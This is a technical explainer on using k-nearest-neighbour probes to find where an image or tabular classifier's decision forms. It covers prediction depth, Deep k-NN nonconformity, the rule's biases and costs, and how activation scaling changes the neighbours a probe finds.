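# Locating where a neural network's decision forms with k-nearest-neighbour probes

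## Reading a network layer by layer with nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) probe is a simple classifier that researchers attach to a layer of a trained neural network to find out what can already be read from that layer's output. The probe compares the layer's output for a new input with its outputs for a set of labelled examples, finds the k closest examples, and returns their most common label. With a probe at every layer, each input yields a sequence of labels. For a photograph of a cat, the sequence might be frog, dog, cat, cat, cat, and the network's final output might be "cat". The layer at which the labels settle is a candidate for where the network's decision forms, but the later layers may not use the label that the probe recovers there.

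### A classifier as a chain of layers

An image classifier turns an array of pixel values into one of a fixed list of classes. It does so in steps, the layers, and each layer takes the output of the one before as its own input. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network of $l$ layers as a nest of functions:

$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(f_{l-2}(\dots f_0(x)))$$

Every layer contains weights, adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Training runs a large collection of labelled examples through the network and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce its errors. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network applies the same calculation to every input.

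A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs. A representation is the vector of activations that an input produces at one point in the network. The raw pixels and the final list of class probabilities also count as representations. The vectors in between can be very long. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports that the early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, output a few million activations each. Each vector marks a point in a space with one dimension per activation, so any two photographs have a distance between them at every layer. A k-NN probe uses these distances to find an input's nearest neighbours.

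Layers use a few recurring operations, most of which change the distances. The basic one is the weighted sum. A dense layer computes each output from all of its inputs, while a convolution slides one small set of weights across the image to produce a channel, a map of how strongly a pattern appears at each position. An activation function usually follows the weighted sum. The most common is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, so (2, −3) becomes (2, 0). Without a nonlinear function like this, a chain of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

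Normalisation rescales activations to keep their size under control. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, give one formula for the whole family:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of activations, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. The variants differ in which activations they pool. BatchNorm pools one channel across a whole batch of images, LayerNorm pools all the activations of a single example, and GroupNorm divides an example's channels into groups and pools within each. This difference matters for probing because, after training, BatchNorm uses a stored mean and variance and so applies the same shift and scaling to every input, while LayerNorm computes new statistics for each input and can make distant points coincide. For example, before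 the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm maps both (6, 2) and (60, 20) to (1, −1). *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposes RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, LayerNorm and RMSNorm act on the vector of one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes.

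Many networks also have residual layers, each of which adds its result to its input, $x \mapsto x + r(x)$, so the input remains part of the output. Transformers do this in every block and pass the running sum of block outputs, called the residual stream, from layer to layer.

At the very end, a dense layer produces one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

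$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{z_m}}$$

The class with the largest $p_j$ is the network's final prediction, right or wrong.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

A k-NN probe needs a reference set: labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, usually the training set, whose representations the probe searches. Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the representation of input $x$ at layer $\ell$. The probe computes the distance $\lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x_i) \rVert$ to every stored example, keeps the set $N_k$ of the $k$ examples with the smallest distances, and counts their labels:

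$$\hat{y}_\ell(x) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i \in N_k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

The bracket is 1 when stored example $i$ has the label $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $c$ and the probe returns the label with the most votes. The rule has no weights to fit, so choosing $k$, the distance and the reference set fully defines the probe.

An invented example shows how the vote can change between two layers. Suppose a network's first layer outputs two activations, $(a, b)$, and its second, a dense layer followed by ReLU, outputs $(\max(0, a-b), \max(0, b-a))$. The reference set contains three cats and three dogs. A new photograph of a cat produces activations of (4, 3) in the first layer and therefore (1, 0) in the second.

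| Stored image | Layer 1 | Distance to new photo | Layer 2 | Distance to new photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | (5, 3) | 1.00 | (2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Cat B | (8, 6) | 5.00 | (2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Cat C | (1, 0) | 4.24 | (1, 0) | 0.00 |
| Dog D | (3, 4) | 1.41 | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Dog E | (4, 5) | 2.00 | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Dog F | (0, 2) | 4.12 | (0, 2) | 2.24 |

With $k = 3$, the nearest neighbours in the first layer are cat A, dog D and dog E, so the probe returns "dog" by two votes to one. In the second layer, all three are cats, so it returns "cat". If the second layer's two numbers are the network's logits for cat and dog, softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27, and the final prediction is also "cat".

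Cats have $a$ larger than $b$ and dogs the reverse, but the images also differ widely in $a + b$, which might stand for something like brightness. In the first layer, brightness dominates the distances, and two dogs about as bright as the test image outvote the cats. The second layer keeps only the difference $a - b$, so brightness no longer affects the distances. Real probes work the same way with far more neighbours and dimensions. Papernot and McDaniel use $k = 75$, and to search quickly among vectors of tens of thousands of activations, they use hashing to pick out a short list of likely neighbours before making any exact comparison.

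### Why the network stays frozen

A probe is a separate classifier used to test what can be predicted from the representations of a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. One kind is the k-NN probe, and another is the linear probe, which predicts the label from weighted sums of a layer's activations $h$. Alain and Bengio write the linear probe as $\operatorname{softmax}(W h + b)$ and fit the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ separately at each layer, with the same training objective as the network's last layer.

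The separation matters because if the probe's errors were used to update the network's weights, the layers would change to help the probe succeed, and its readings would no longer describe the original network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points. Freezing the network also saves computation, since one can run each image through it once and store the representations. With ResNet-50, a residual image classifier, they could run about 100 images a second through the network, but read about 6,000 stored representations a second from disk. Researchers who train general-purpose encoders probe them frozen for much the same reasons. *LeJEPA* (2025), a paper on training without labels, describes k-NN probing as standard for judging such encoders, though its own version counts the votes of all stored examples within a fixed radius, so the number of neighbours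 varies by input.

There is a puzzle in all this. The pixels already contain everything the network will ever have to go on, so it may seem odd that a label should be easier to read further in. Alain and Bengio put the point in terms of mutual information $I$, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If $Y$ is the label, and the second representation $h_2$ depends only on the first, $h_1$, then

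$$I(Y; h_2) \le I(Y; h_1)$$

and no layer can add information about the label. What a layer can do is put the information into a more convenient form. In the cat-and-dog case the first layer already separates the classes perfectly, if one knows to look at $a - b$. A linear probe with weights 1 and −1 would find this at once, while the k-NN probe fails because it weighs brightness equally. So a k-NN probe that returns the wrong label has not shown that the label's information is missing. It has shown that the input does not yet lie among examples of its own class.

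*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing in language research, notes that a probe's score also depends on the probe and its dataset, as well as on the network and the data used to train it. Changing $k$ or the reference set can therefore change a k-NN probe's result on the same frozen network.

### Readable, matching, used

People ask three different things of a probe, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one and reporting another.

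To test whether the label can be read at this layer, one compares the probe's output with the true label on many inputs outside the reference set and reports how often they match. This test does not use the network's own answer.

Does the readout match the final prediction? Now the comparison is with the network's output, including its mistakes. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, define a quantity for this,

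$$P_{\text{SAME}}(M) = p\big(f_M(s) = f_{\text{DNN}}(s)\big),$$

the probability that a simple classifier $M$, such as a k-NN probe, gives the same class as the deep network for an example $s$. Suppose a network takes a husky for a wolf. A probe halfway through that returns "husky" has read the true label and disagrees with the network; a later probe that returns "wolf" is wrong and agrees with it. Anyone who wants to know where the network's answer forms, as opposed to where the right answer becomes available, has to count the second probe as the match. The stored examples still carry the labels from the dataset, as in the probes that *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds from training data. The "wolf" readout therefore means that the husky's representation has moved in among images with the label "wolf".

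It is tempting to conclude, when a probe gets the husky right and the network does not, that the network had the answer and lost it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains why this does not follow. Let $Y$ be the correct label, $h$ the last representation before the output, $z$ the scores that the network computes from it, and $c^{*}$ the top-scoring class. With $H$ for the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once one knows the other quantity,

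$$H(Y \mid c^{*}) \ge H(Y \mid z) \ge H(Y \mid h).$$

Picking the top score discards the others. Together, the scores may still hold enough information for a good decoder to recover "husky", even when "wolf" scores highest. A probe that beats the network on its errors therefore shows that the top score went to the wrong class, but not that information was lost between the representation $h$ and the scores $z$. Showing that loss requires comparing a decoder of $h$ with a decoder of $z$.

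Neither comparison so far can show whether the network uses what the probe reads, because both look only at the network's results and leave its computation unchanged. Belinkov traces the difficulty to the network and the probe being trained in separate steps, since nothing in the probe's training tests what the network relies on. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing an activation or removing a component and seeing whether the output changes. If we move the new photograph's first-layer representation in the invented network from (4, 3) to (9, 8), its three nearest neighbours become cat B, dog E and cat A, and the first-layer probe switches from "dog" to "cat". The second layer still outputs (1, 0), and the network's probabilities do not change, because the first-layer probe was responding to brightness, which the rest of the network does not use. Huang and Chang (2025),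 in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, describe this as the distinction between information that is present and information that is used, and found that the two can differ in a trained network as well.

### From linear probes to a depth for each input

By Belinkov's account, language researchers began training classifiers on learned representations around 2015, using word vectors. In 2016 Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes throughout image classifiers and proposed them as a general tool for tracking what happens from layer to layer. Two years later, Papernot and McDaniel used nearest neighbours instead, searching for them at every layer to check whether the training data support the network's prediction for a given input. Cohen and colleagues also fitted both k-NN and linear classifiers along the layers to study how memorising the training data relates to generalising to new data.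 *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) then used k-NN probes to define each input's prediction depth, the earliest layer at which the probe and all later probes agree with the network's final prediction.

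## From a stack of probes to a depth for each input

Prediction depth turns the sequence of labels that a stack of k-NN probes returns for an input into a single number.

### The rule, step by step

Baldock and colleagues first run the whole training set through the trained network and store every image's representation at each probed point. The input pixels are layer 0 and the softmax output is the last layer. The points in between depend on the architecture, and where to probe within a layer is a separate choice. ResNet18, a residual image classifier, has 11 probes in all, and VGG16, a plain stack of convolutions, has 15.

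A new image then goes through the same network. At each probed point, its $k = 30$ nearest stored neighbours vote, and the winning label is the readout for that layer. Finally, one compares the readouts with the network's final prediction, beginning at the softmax and walking back towards the input for as long as the labels match. The earliest layer in this unbroken run is the prediction depth. With $\hat{y}_m(x)$ for the readout at layer $m$, $L$ for the softmax layer and $c^{*}(x)$ for the final prediction,

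$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_m(x) = c^{*}(x) \text{ for every } m = \ell, \ell+1, \dots, L\}$$

Here is how the rule treats four images in an invented network with probes at layers 0 to 6. The network's final prediction is "dog" for all four.

| Image | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (softmax) | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | dog | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | 3 |
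| B | cat | dog | cat | dog | dog | cat | dog | 6 |
| C | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | 0 |
| D | cat | dog | cat | dog | dog | dog | cat | none |

For image A, every readout from layer 3 on is "dog", so the depth is 3. Layer 1 also gives "dog", but that doesn't count because layer 2 goes back to "cat". Image B differs from A by a single vote, at layer 5, which raises its depth to 6. Image C has depth 0 because its pixels are already closest to those of dog images and every later layer also gives "dog".

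Image D has no depth because the softmax probe's prediction differs from the network's. Such images are rare because training separates the classes in the softmax output, so an image the network classifies as a dog nearly always lies among stored dog images there. Baldock and colleagues found no images without a depth in the large majority of their models, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 in the rest.

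The depth counts probes, so a depth of 8 is near the end of ResNet18 but only a little past the middle of VGG16. For some comparisons between architectures, the paper therefore rescales each network's depths to run from 0 to 1.

The rule needs only one label per layer, so it also works with readouts other than k-NN probes. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) applies it to language models with a tuned lens, a small trained translator that turns each layer's residual stream into scores for possible output words. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to TabPFN-3, a transformer that predicts labels for new rows of a table from labelled rows supplied alongside them. It reads out each of the 24 layers with the model's own output stage, which closely resembles a k-NN vote. The stage weights every labelled row by its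 similarity to the new row and adds up the weights for each class. At the last layer this readout is the model's prediction, so every new row has a depth and case D can't arise.

### Why the target is the network's answer

One could instead look for the earliest layer from which onward all probes return the true label. The result would be the same for images the network classifies correctly, but misclassified images would usually have no such layer, because the probe at the softmax almost always returns the network's wrong answer.

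The VGG16 that Baldock and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, is 45% accurate, so more than half of the images would need a second rule. They prefer a definition that treats right and wrong answers alike.

It also makes the depths of errors informative. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* introduces DifficultyEyes, an interactive tool that shows prediction depth beside two other measures of an image's difficulty: the share of its nearest neighbours in pixel space that carry a different label, and how often human annotators disagreed with the official label. The paper tests the tool on a VGG16 with 89.93% accuracy on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. The network misclassifies a truck whose cabin is missing from the picture as a ship. The prediction depth is very low, which means that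 the k-nearest-neighbour probes classified the truck as a ship from almost the first layer onward.

The tool also showed the reverse. In a group of images that looked difficult at every layer, the inner-layer readouts for many of the cats were consistently "cat", but the network's final answer was something else. These images have a late depth because the network's answer becomes readable only near the end. A rule based on the true label might have made them seem easy.

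Baldock and colleagues also considered a definition without probes, the number of layers a network needs to classify an image correctly when that image is left out of training. Measuring this separately for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with ten sizes of network, would take half a million training runs. More fundamentally, networks of different depths favour different patterns, so an image that is harder than another for a shallow network may be easier for a deep one. The experiment would show how difficulty changes with architecture, which Baldock and colleagues think could be worth knowing, but not where a decision forms inside one trained network. A third alternative kept the probes but made them linear, using logistic regression.

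### How stray votes push the depth up

Image B shows the rule's weak spot. Every probe after the true depth has a veto, and the more probes there are, the likelier it is that one of them uses it by accident. If each of $m$ later probes errs independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With ten later probes, each with an error rate of 2%, about 18% of the depths would be too high.

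The errors are also large, because the depth jumps past the last stray vote, wherever it falls. If the ten probes sit between the true depth and the softmax, the affected images jump by almost seven layers on average, and the mean depth over all images rises by 1.2 layers. An accidental agreement lowers the depth only if it comes directly before the unbroken run, and then usually by one layer, so noise mostly pushes depths upwards. It most affects images that settle early, because they have the most later probes. With 24 later probes, the same 2% would inflate 38% of depths.

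Treating the probes' failures as independent is a simplification. An image's neighbours in one layer are often still its neighbours in the next, so stray votes probably cluster on the same images. The share of depths that are too high would be 2% if all ten probes failed on the same images and 20% if no two failed on the same image.

In one real measurement, the disagreement rate is well above 2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares k-NN readouts with the final predictions of TabICL, another transformer for tables, on 49 datasets with five random seeds each. With $k = 5$ and Euclidean distance, the readout agrees with the model on 81.7% of rows when applied to the raw input, 88.5% after the first layer and 93.6% after the twelfth and last. In the last four layers, the disagreement is 7.7%, 7.6%, 6.5% and 6.4%. Depending on how much these overlap, between 7.7%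 and 28.2% of rows have at least one disagreement in those layers. The figures aren't pure error rates, because the model's answer may really form that late on some of these rows. A vote among five neighbours is also easier to change than a vote among thirty. Still, applying the rule here would assign late depths to a sizeable group of rows without showing which of them were really decided late.

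Readouts also change from layer to layer when they come from the model's own output stage. Gong and colleagues found that 72.2% of 105,801 table rows matched the final class at layer 9 and changed class at most once across the 24 layers. Another 15.8% also matched at layer 9 but changed class more than once. For rows like these, the depth can depend heavily on whether one takes the first layer that agrees with the final class or the start of the last unbroken run of agreement.

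The obvious remedy is to let more neighbours vote. Baldock and colleagues compared $k = 3$, 10 and 30 after every operation of a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and found that changing $k$ altered the probes' accuracy about as much as retraining the network from a different random start. But accuracy averages over images, so it stays the same if one image's readout flips from right to wrong and another's from wrong to right, even though both images' depths may change. The test therefore supports the choice of $k$ for average curves more than for the depth of a particular image.

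In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) discard close votes instead. They wanted to catch networks relying on misleading cues, such as the grass behind a cow, during training, and half-trained networks produce many close votes. In their two-class tasks with $k = 29$, a layer's vote is invalid if a class's share is within 0.1 of one half, or 12 to 17 of the 29 neighbours. If this happens in any of the last three layers, the image's depth is undefined. The rule covers the layers where a stray vote would increase the depth most, but a close vote in an earlier layer still counts in full. They report that their results do not depend on $k$ between 5 and 30.

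The rule could also ignore a single dissenting probe. Image B would then get depth 3, as it arguably should. But image A, which had no stray vote, would drop from 3 to 1, because the rule would also ignore the "cat" at layer 2. Averaging is safer. For many of their analyses, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks and took an image's mean depth across them, which reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove the upward bias. Another option is to average over many inputs before picking a layer, as the onset-layer rule for transformers does, but this loses the separate depth for each input.

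### When the image is in its own reference set

Baldock and colleagues compute depths for both training images and held-out validation images. A training image's own representation is in the reference set, at distance 0, so unless it is removed, the image is its own nearest neighbour in every layer and votes for its own label. Baldock and colleagues do not say whether they remove it.

If a training image counted itself as a neighbour with $k = 1$, every probe would return its dataset label, and every training image that the network classifies as labelled would have depth 0. With $k = 30$, the image's own vote replaces only one other. Suppose a training image is labelled "bird" and its 30 nearest other images are 15 birds and 15 airplanes, the farthest being an airplane. Counting the image itself replaces that airplane's vote with one for bird, which changes a 15–15 tie to 16–14 for bird.

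The direction of the bias is at least predictable. Counting the image as its own neighbour can't take a vote away from its given label or add one to any other label. Ties aside, if the depth changes at all, it falls when the network's final prediction matches the given label and rises when it doesn't.

This matters because the paper compares an image's depth when it is in the training set with its depth when it is held out. It treats the first as a measure of how hard it is to connect the image to its given class, and the second as a measure of how hard it is to classify an image never seen before. An extra vote for the label when the image is in the training set would by itself create a small gap between the two depths. An easy fix is to search for 31 neighbours and drop the image itself.

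### Deep k-NN: adding up the layers

Papernot and McDaniel combine the same kind of stack in another way: their method, Deep k-NN, adds up the neighbours from all layers. For a candidate label $j$, it counts the neighbours that carry some other label:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\{\, i \in N_k^{(\ell)}(x) : y_i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

where $N_k^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest stored examples at layer $\ell$. They call this count the nonconformity of $x$ with the label $j$. Whether a given count is high depends on the network and the task, so the method needs a yardstick, the calibration set: labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. Let $A$ be the collection of their nonconformities, each computed with the example's true label. Then

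$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

is the share of calibration examples that fit their own label no better than $x$ fits $j$. Deep k-NN predicts the label with the largest $p_j$, and this largest value is the prediction's credibility.

In the two-layer cat-and-dog network from the introduction, with $k = 3$, the new photograph had one cat and two dogs as neighbours in the first layer and three cats in the second. Its nonconformity is therefore 2 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". Suppose ten calibration images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. Four of them are at least 2, so "cat" gets 0.4, and one is at least 4, so "dog" gets 0.1. Deep k-NN predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.4.

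Because the formula is a sum, it ignores the order of the layers. Suppose two images pass through a seven-probe stack with $k = 30$. One has 30 dissenting neighbours at layer 0 and none afterwards, and the other has 30 at layer 5 and none elsewhere. Their nonconformity is the same, but their prediction depths are 1 and 6. The sum does reflect the size of each majority, which prediction depth ignores, and a single narrow vote can't change it much. Deep k-NN is therefore more robust for judging whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't show where the answer forms.

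Papernot and McDaniel tested it on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, with 750 or 850 calibration images. It classified ordinary test images about as accurately as the networks it was built on: 99.1% against 99.2% on the digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on the house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on the signs. When the digit network was given letters instead of digits, its softmax assigned its answer an average probability of 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. When the house-number network was given photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 52% and 15%. They also found digits that were mislabelled in the datasets, because the method gave high credibility to a different label.

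They then tried adversarial examples, images with small alterations designed to make the network fail. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a very small alteration, the digit network was 0.7% accurate and Deep k-NN was 94.4% accurate, because many neighbours in the early layers still had the original label. Against the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps, Deep k-NN was only 16.8% accurate, though most of its wrong answers had low credibility. An attack aimed directly at the first layer's representation succeeded on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers. They say it succeeded by altering the images enough that people would find them ambiguous or see the wrong digit too. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) later tested the method with a stronger attack, so the 2018 accuracies only show how well it did against the attacks of that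 time.

### Memory and search time

A k-NN probe has to store the training set's representations. A VGG16 for images of 32 × 32 pixels outputs 65,536 activations after its first convolution and about 280,000 over all 15 probed points. At four bytes per number, that is 1.1 megabytes per image and 56 gigabytes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. An exact search compares a new image with every stored image at every probed point, so computing the depth for one image requires squaring and summing about 14 billion differences.

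Processing one layer at a time limits memory use to the 13 gigabytes needed for the largest layer, because only the labels of the 30 nearest neighbours have to be kept once a layer is finished. But each network needs its own store, so using 250 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, as Baldock and colleagues did, means building 250 stores per combination.

Deep k-NN saves search time by hashing. DifficultyEyes has to respond while someone is clicking through images, so *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* combines Annoy, a software library for approximate nearest-neighbour search, with principal component analysis, which keeps only the coordinates along the directions in which the stored representations vary most. Keeping 100 directions, for instance, would shrink the 13 gigabytes of the first convolution to 20 megabytes. Even so, the paper leaves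 deeper layers and data other than images to future work. Murali and colleagues, who had medical images of up to 512 × 512 pixels, used only a subset of the training data as the reference set and shrank every channel to 8 × 8 positions before the search. This reduces a 256 × 256 channel from 65,536 numbers to 64.

These shortcuts can change the votes. Approximate search sometimes misses a true neighbour, and principal component analysis may discard a direction that varies little but separates the classes. In the first layer of the cat-and-dog network, most of the variation is in brightness, so keeping only the main direction would preserve brightness and lose most of the difference between cats and dogs. A few changed votes barely affect a probe's average accuracy, but prediction depth is more sensitive, because one flipped readout in a late layer can move an image from depth 3 to depth 6.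 It is therefore worth computing exact depths for a few hundred images and counting how many the shortcut changes.

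## Distance between activations: scale, dimension and hubs

Fitting a linear probe determines how much each activation counts. A k-NN probe has no weights to fit, so this depends on the distance measure, which is chosen in advance. Euclidean distance, the usual choice, adds up the squared differences in each activation with equal weight. A unit whose values range from 0 to 100 therefore affects the distance far more than one whose values range from 0 to 1, even if the rest of the network relies mainly on the unit with the smaller range.

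### Which changes keep the neighbours

Suppose one replaces every representation $h$ at a layer with $T(h) = \alpha Q h + b$. Here $b$ shifts all points by the same amount, $\alpha \neq 0$ scales them uniformly, and $Q$ rotates or reflects them, so $Q^\top Q = I$. The shift cancels when one point is subtracted from another, which leaves

$$\lVert T(h) - T(h') \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 (h-h')^\top Q^\top Q\,(h-h') = \alpha^2 \lVert h-h' \rVert^2.$$

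Every distance changes by the same factor $|\alpha|$, so the nearest neighbours and their votes stay the same. Renumbering a layer's units is also a rotation or reflection, so their order doesn't matter.

For a general invertible matrix $A$, the squared distance becomes

$$\lVert Ah - Ah' \rVert^2 = (h-h')^\top A^\top A\,(h-h').$$

Any such matrix amounts to a rotation or reflection, then a stretch of each axis by its own positive factor, then another rotation or reflection. Only the stretch can reorder distances. If two of its factors differ, there are points whose order it changes, as *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves with a counterexample. How much it can change depends on the gaps between distances. With a largest factor $s_{\max}$ and a smallest factor $s_{\min}$, a stored point at distance $r$ from the query stays ahead of one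 at distance $R$ whenever

$$\frac{R}{r} > \frac{s_{\max}}{s_{\min}}.$$

So tripling one axis can't reorder two points if one is more than three times as far away as the other.

A linear probe can undo the stretch. If $Wh + c$ are its scores for the original representations, then

$$Wh + c = (WA^{-1})(Ah+b) + (c - WA^{-1}b),$$

so a probe with weights $WA^{-1}$ gives every input the same scores after the change. Fitting without a penalty on large weights can therefore reach exactly the same lowest error. With a penalty this no longer holds, because $W$ and $WA^{-1}$ differ in size. *LeJEPA* proves a related result for linear probes with a squared penalty: if the representation varies more in some directions than in others, there is always a task on which the probe has a larger systematic error than it would with equal variances.

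### Two networks with the same outputs and different depths

A network's weights can produce such a stretch without changing its outputs. In a ReLU network without normalisation, suppose we multiply one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3. Since $\max(0, 3a) = 3\max(0, a)$, the unit's activation triples, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase exactly.

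Suppose the network has one hidden layer with two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and computes the logits $z_A = h_1 + 1$ and $z_B = h_2$. The reference set contains one example of each class, and $k = 1$. After $h_1$ is rescaled, the first logit is $z_A = h_1/3 + 1$.

| Input | Hidden layer | Distance to query | Rescaled hidden layer | Distance to query | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0, 0) | – | (0, 0) | – | 0.73 |
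| Stored example, class A | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.88 |
| Stored example, class B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.27 |

Both networks assign the query to class A with the same probability. In the original network, the hidden-layer probe also returns A, so the prediction depth is at most 1. In the rescaled network, the nearest neighbour is the example of class B, so the hidden-layer probe disagrees with the final prediction and the depth is 2, the softmax layer. Prediction depth therefore depends on more than the function a network computes, because two networks with identical outputs on every input can have different depths.

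This freedom exists in networks that researchers have actually probed. Baldock and colleagues trained their VGG16 networks without batch normalisation, so one could rescale any channel in the same way. With a factor $s_j > 0$ for each unit $j$, the squared distance at that layer becomes

$$\sum_j s_j^2\,(h_j - h'_j)^2,$$

and every choice of factors leaves the network's outputs alone. In residual networks the choice is narrower, because a channel must keep the same scale in all the blocks that add to it. Normalisation layers also change the metric, in ways that depend on where the probe reads.

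If two networks return the same probabilities for the same pixels, their probes agree at the input and at the softmax.

### How far the final representations can differ

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, work out what equal outputs imply about the last representation before the output. Let $\gamma(x)$ be this representation, with $d$ activations, and let the matrix $\Lambda$ turn it into $n$ output scores, $\Lambda\gamma(x)$. A second network has $\gamma_*$ and $\Lambda_*$. Assume that the representations $\gamma(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions and that both matrices have rank $d$. If

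$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

then there is exactly one invertible matrix $A$ with

$$\gamma_*(x) = A^{-\top}\gamma(x), \qquad \Lambda_* = \Lambda A^\top.$$

To prove this, we choose $d$ independent rows of $\Lambda$ and the same rows of $\Lambda_*$, which are also independent. This gives two invertible square matrices, $\Lambda_d$ and $V_d$, with $V_d\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda_d\gamma(x)$. Hence $\gamma_*(x) = V_d^{-1}\Lambda_d\gamma(x)$, where the matrix $V_d^{-1}\Lambda_d$ is the same for every input.

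If the output layer has offsets, the two representations may also differ by a shift, which makes the relation affine. If the scores have a mean squared difference of at most $\varepsilon^2$, a linear map still takes one representation to the other with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma_0^2$, where $\sigma_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the second network's output matrix.

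The rank condition requires at least as many outputs as activations. A language model with 4,096 activations and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens can meet it, but a VGG16 with ten classes and 512 final activations can't. The VGG16's output layer discards most directions in activation space, so equal outputs constrain the representation even less.

Because the output matrix can compensate for any $A$, every possible stretch of the final representation occurs in some network with identical scores. We can infer that a Euclidean k-NN probe can return different labels in these networks, while an unpenalised linear probe can give the same scores in all of them. Lee and Kondor argue that a probe meant to reveal something about a representation regardless of its coordinates should belong to a family that affine changes leave unchanged. They show that the only such finite-dimensional families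 of continuous scores are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1. Nearest-neighbour probes that use a fixed Euclidean distance do not meet this requirement. The theorem covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may obey weaker, richer or approximate symmetries.

### Are the coordinates arbitrary?

Researchers who compare representations between networks have also disagreed about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports the argument that a measure should ignore all invertible linear maps because a linear layer directly afterwards could reverse any of them, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but not arbitrary stretches,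 partly because of how networks train.

One step of gradient descent is enough to see why training matters here. Suppose a layer computes $z = Wh$, and training on example $x_1$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g\, h(x_1)^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $z$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The output for another example, $x_2$, then changes by

$$-\eta\, g\, \langle h(x_1), h(x_2) \rangle.$$

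What the network learns from one example carries over to another in proportion to the inner product of their activations. Rotating the activations preserves all inner products, and scaling them uniformly has the same effect as changing the step size. Stretching them more in some directions than in others changes which examples influence each other. If one rescaled a single unit by 3 and continued training, the original and rescaled networks would soon compute different functions.

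Training therefore shapes the scales in a network, and training from an ordinary random start is unlikely to produce the hand-made rescaling in the example. Baldock and colleagues also found that prediction depths correlate strongly between networks trained from different random starts, which would be surprising if the scales were purely accidental. But networks trained by the same recipe could share the same quirks of scale. A frozen network also takes no more gradient steps. It computes weighted sums, and nothing in an ordinary image classifier measures the Euclidean distance to stored examples. The reply therefore supports comparing depths within a network, or between networks trained alike, more than it supports treating the depth as a fact about the computation.

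### Distances between thousands of activations

Early layers output tens of thousands of activations, and in so many dimensions the distances between independent random points are nearly equal. Suppose two points have $d$ activations each, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. Their squared distance is a sum of $d$ terms, with mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation of about 1 however large $d$ gets. With 300 activations, the typical distance is 24.5. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, simulated 10,000 such distances and found none below 20 and most around 25. With the 65,536 activations of VGG16's first convolution, the typical distance would be 362, and the standard deviation would still be about 1.

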